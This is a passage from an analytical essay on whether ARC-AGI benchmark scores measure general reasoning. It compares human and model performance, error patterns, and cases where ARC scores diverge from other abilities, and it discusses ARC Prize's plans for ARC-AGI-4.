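A fairly hard game can pass this check. If each player has a one in five chance of finishing a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two out of ten will finish it. The Foundation also chose the 135 games it released from 414 that it tested.

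ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. The hidden games are harder, so people probably finish them less often.

| Version | Human score ARC Prize gives | What an average person does |
|---|---|---|
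| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | Solves 76.2% of the public training puzzles and 64.2% of the public evaluation puzzles in up to three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Solves about 53% of the puzzles, by the online post's estimate |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Finishes 42% of attempts at the public games |

GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is one system's score, while the human 100% is for the panel as a whole, so the matching figures do not mean that the model and a typical person are equal.

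People's failures are also hard to interpret. In the game cd82, players who got past the second level almost always finished, so the difficulty lay in finding out how the game worked. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels, and most of them got stuck near the end, where the designers expect players to combine what they have learned. Many people also probably gave up while they still had time to learn the rules, since players had about 20 minutes per game but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six.

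### Errors in people and models

People and models make similar kinds of mistakes on the static puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* compares wrong answers from the H-ARC participants with those of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second run at three levels of reasoning effort. Altered versions of the correct program reproduced about half of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the models' errors.

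The most common mistake, in both people and the models, was to pair the right action with the wrong feature. In puzzle b230c067, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. Many people turned the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstration pairs but not the third. Mistakes of this kind accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method could reconstruct.

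Both groups also tended to use rules simpler than the correct one. The programs reconstructed from people's errors on the training puzzles were 19% shorter than the correct programs. The method favours short programs, but when the researchers used it to reproduce correct answers, the programs were only 5% shorter. GPT-OSS-120B used simpler rules at lower reasoning effort. Only 1.7% of the reconstructed human errors came from a rule that fitted every demonstration pair but gave the wrong output, so ambiguous puzzles cannot explain many of the errors.

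People seem to check the example pairs in order and stop early. When a person's wrong rule fitted only some of the pairs in a training puzzle, it fitted the first pair or pairs in 41% of cases and the last in 17%. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed the same tendency.

Other differences in the errors suggest that people and models work differently. Unnecessary arithmetic, such as doubling a number or adding one, appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors. This fits the earlier finding that models given grids as digits sometimes use numerical shortcuts. People more often left out a single step of drawing or recolouring.

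The most relevant comparison for construct validity is whether people and models find the same puzzles hard. The study ranked the 400 training puzzles by how often people solved them and by how often each model did, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings matched, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations were only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. However, half of the correlations among models compared GPT-OSS-120B with itself at a different level of effort.

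Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.6% of the puzzles on a single attempt, more than the human average, but the order of difficulty was different for the model than for people. A person and a model with the same score may therefore have solved quite different puzzles. Some of the mismatch must come from the format, since people saw coloured squares and the models were given text. Having only ten attempts per puzzle from each model configuration also lowers the measured correlation between human and model difficulty. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that an ARC score measures one ability that people and models share.

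People and models can both win ARC-AGI-3 games, but with different kinds of knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that people gave only a rough description of a game's rules in half of the playthroughs they completed, compared with 14% for models. In the game tu93, one player understood that an enemy followed the player's path and planned a detour to lure it away, without knowing how far behind it would be. In the same game, a model recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five exact row numbers and worked out how long a round trip took. Some of this precision comes from the harness, since one harness in the study, Schema, has the model write the rules as a program.

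Models and people corrected their false beliefs about the rules at similar rates, 76% for models (451 of 593) and 73% for people (11 of 15). The human figure is very uncertain because it includes only false beliefs that players revealed while thinking aloud.

### High ARC scores without other abilities

People who score well on a reasoning test usually have many other abilities too, because the same mind has to do everything. A machine can score well without those abilities. Vakde's small transformer, which has learned nothing except ARC puzzles, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than several language models that can answer questions in English and write computer programs. The transformer can do neither, and it could not play an ARC-AGI-3 game without being rebuilt. This also holds for the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where a network with 76 million parameters has since scored 35.69%.

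Such systems show that solving a good share of static ARC puzzles does not require general intelligence, but not that the puzzles can be solved without combining ideas. A program may be able to combine ideas only about coloured grids, much as Deep Blue could plan only in chess. Chollet defines intelligence relative to a set of tasks, and for these systems that set is very small.

The method behind a narrow system may still be useful for other problems. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot, their solver with no neural network, to look for equations instead of grid transformations. The new version rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data. But its developers had to adapt it first, whereas a person who is good at puzzles can try a new kind of problem without such help.

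### Other abilities without high ARC scores

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most striking example in the other direction. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, yet by July 2026 it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any one line is removed, one can choose a set of closed loops in it so that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

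OpenAI found this puzzling, especially since the model had also done well at ordinary video games. It had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and beaten a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after its training data ended. These comparisons are less informative than the proof, because *FireRed* is an old game with many published guides and the cards in *Slay the Spire 2* have their effects printed on them, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player receives no explanation.

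The official harness accounts for a large part of the low score. But even with its memory preserved, a model that had solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades scored lower on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

This fits the view that visual puzzles and mathematics draw on different kinds of abstraction. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a model trained on a lot of mathematics had much less practice exploring unfamiliar games. Either way, in July a low ARC-AGI-3 score was a poor guide to how well a model could reason about other subjects.

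Gemini 3.1 Pro provides a closer comparison because the tasks were more alike. It scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. *DiG-bench* (2026) is a test in which players discover the rules of text-based games. One of its experiments uses five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but show short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules. People also no longer had the advantage of needing fewer steps.

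The model could therefore discover and combine rules like those in ARC-AGI-3 when it did not have to read a grid of 4,096 cells. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the grid. Some of the original puzzles are about space, so the text versions could not reproduce their logic exactly, which may have made them easier. The 0.40% also comes from the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones.

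The best models no longer show this mismatch. They now score near 100% on all three versions of ARC and also do advanced mathematics. Many smaller models still score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3. Unless memory explains the gap, the two scores depend on partly different abilities.

### Whether ARC marked the arrival of reasoning models

ARC Prize's main evidence that its scores go with something important is their timing. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize wrote that ARC had "pinpointed the arrival" of AI reasoning systems in 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation later said that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify this development precisely. It also said that ARC-AGI-2 scores rose during 2025 along with the improvements that made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful.

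The first part of the claim is somewhat convincing. ARC-AGI-1 scores barely changed as language models grew but rose sharply when models began to reason at length before answering. This makes the test useful for noticing when a new method arrives.

But this is a single event, and o3's training on public puzzles and better handling of large grids may explain part of the jump in its score.

The claim about ARC-AGI-2 is harder to defend because the Foundation also believes that leading models have overfitted to both static versions of the test. If so, scores could have risen during 2025 without the models getting equally better at reasoning about new problems.

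Coding and ARC scores could also rise together because developers can train for both in the same way. According to the Foundation, reasoning models do well in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a computer can check their answers exactly. Programming often meets both conditions, and so do the static ARC puzzles. The two abilities might therefore improve at the same time without depending on each other.

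Newer models do better than older ones at almost everything, so across models from several years, ARC scores will correlate with scores on nearly any other benchmark. It would be more informative to compare models released at about the same time and with similar amounts of training. If those with higher ARC scores also did better at unfamiliar tasks with no exact answer key, training on problems with checkable answers could not easily explain the correlation.

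ARC Prize made a similar connection when it released the results of the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that it pointed to recent mathematical results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It said these results rely on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. Mathematical research surely involves all four, but GPT-5.6 Sol had proved its conjecture with a score of 7.8%, so a high ARC-AGI-3 score cannot have been necessary for such work. To show that the score helps predict such work, ARC Prize would need evidence that models with higher scores make more discoveries than similar models with lower scores.

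### New ideas and ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will have tasks that require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. It is meant to target what the organisers call the "invention gap", which the first three versions leave out. In September, after GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had already written that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities.

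The plan implies that a system can do extremely well on the first three versions without inventing anything in this sense. This is consistent with their design, since each static puzzle has a rule its author already knows, and each game has mechanics and goals its designer fixed in advance. The solver has to find something new to it that someone else already knows.

How much ARC-AGI-4 will differ from earlier versions depends on what counts as a new idea. Many inventions combine things that already existed. A solver that derives multiplication from repeated addition, for example, has combined known ideas and also produced one that is new to it. If the new tasks mostly require longer or less obvious combinations, they will extend what ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 test. If they require concepts that a solver cannot build from those it starts with, they will test a different ability, and success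 on the earlier versions may be only weak evidence of it.

Scoring will also be harder, because the designers can't compare a solution with a stored answer, as they can for a puzzle with a single correct grid, when the answer has yet to be invented. They could set a goal that a computer can check and leave the method open, as in a game. But a system might reach the goal by trying a huge number of known methods, so the designers would still need a way to tell invention from search.

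The Foundation says the ARC-AGI series aims to measure the remaining gap between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and it makes new versions as that gap changes. It therefore looks for tasks that people can do and the best AI systems cannot. A low score on ARC-AGI-4 at launch would show that the designers had found such tasks, but not how much those tasks matter for anything else.
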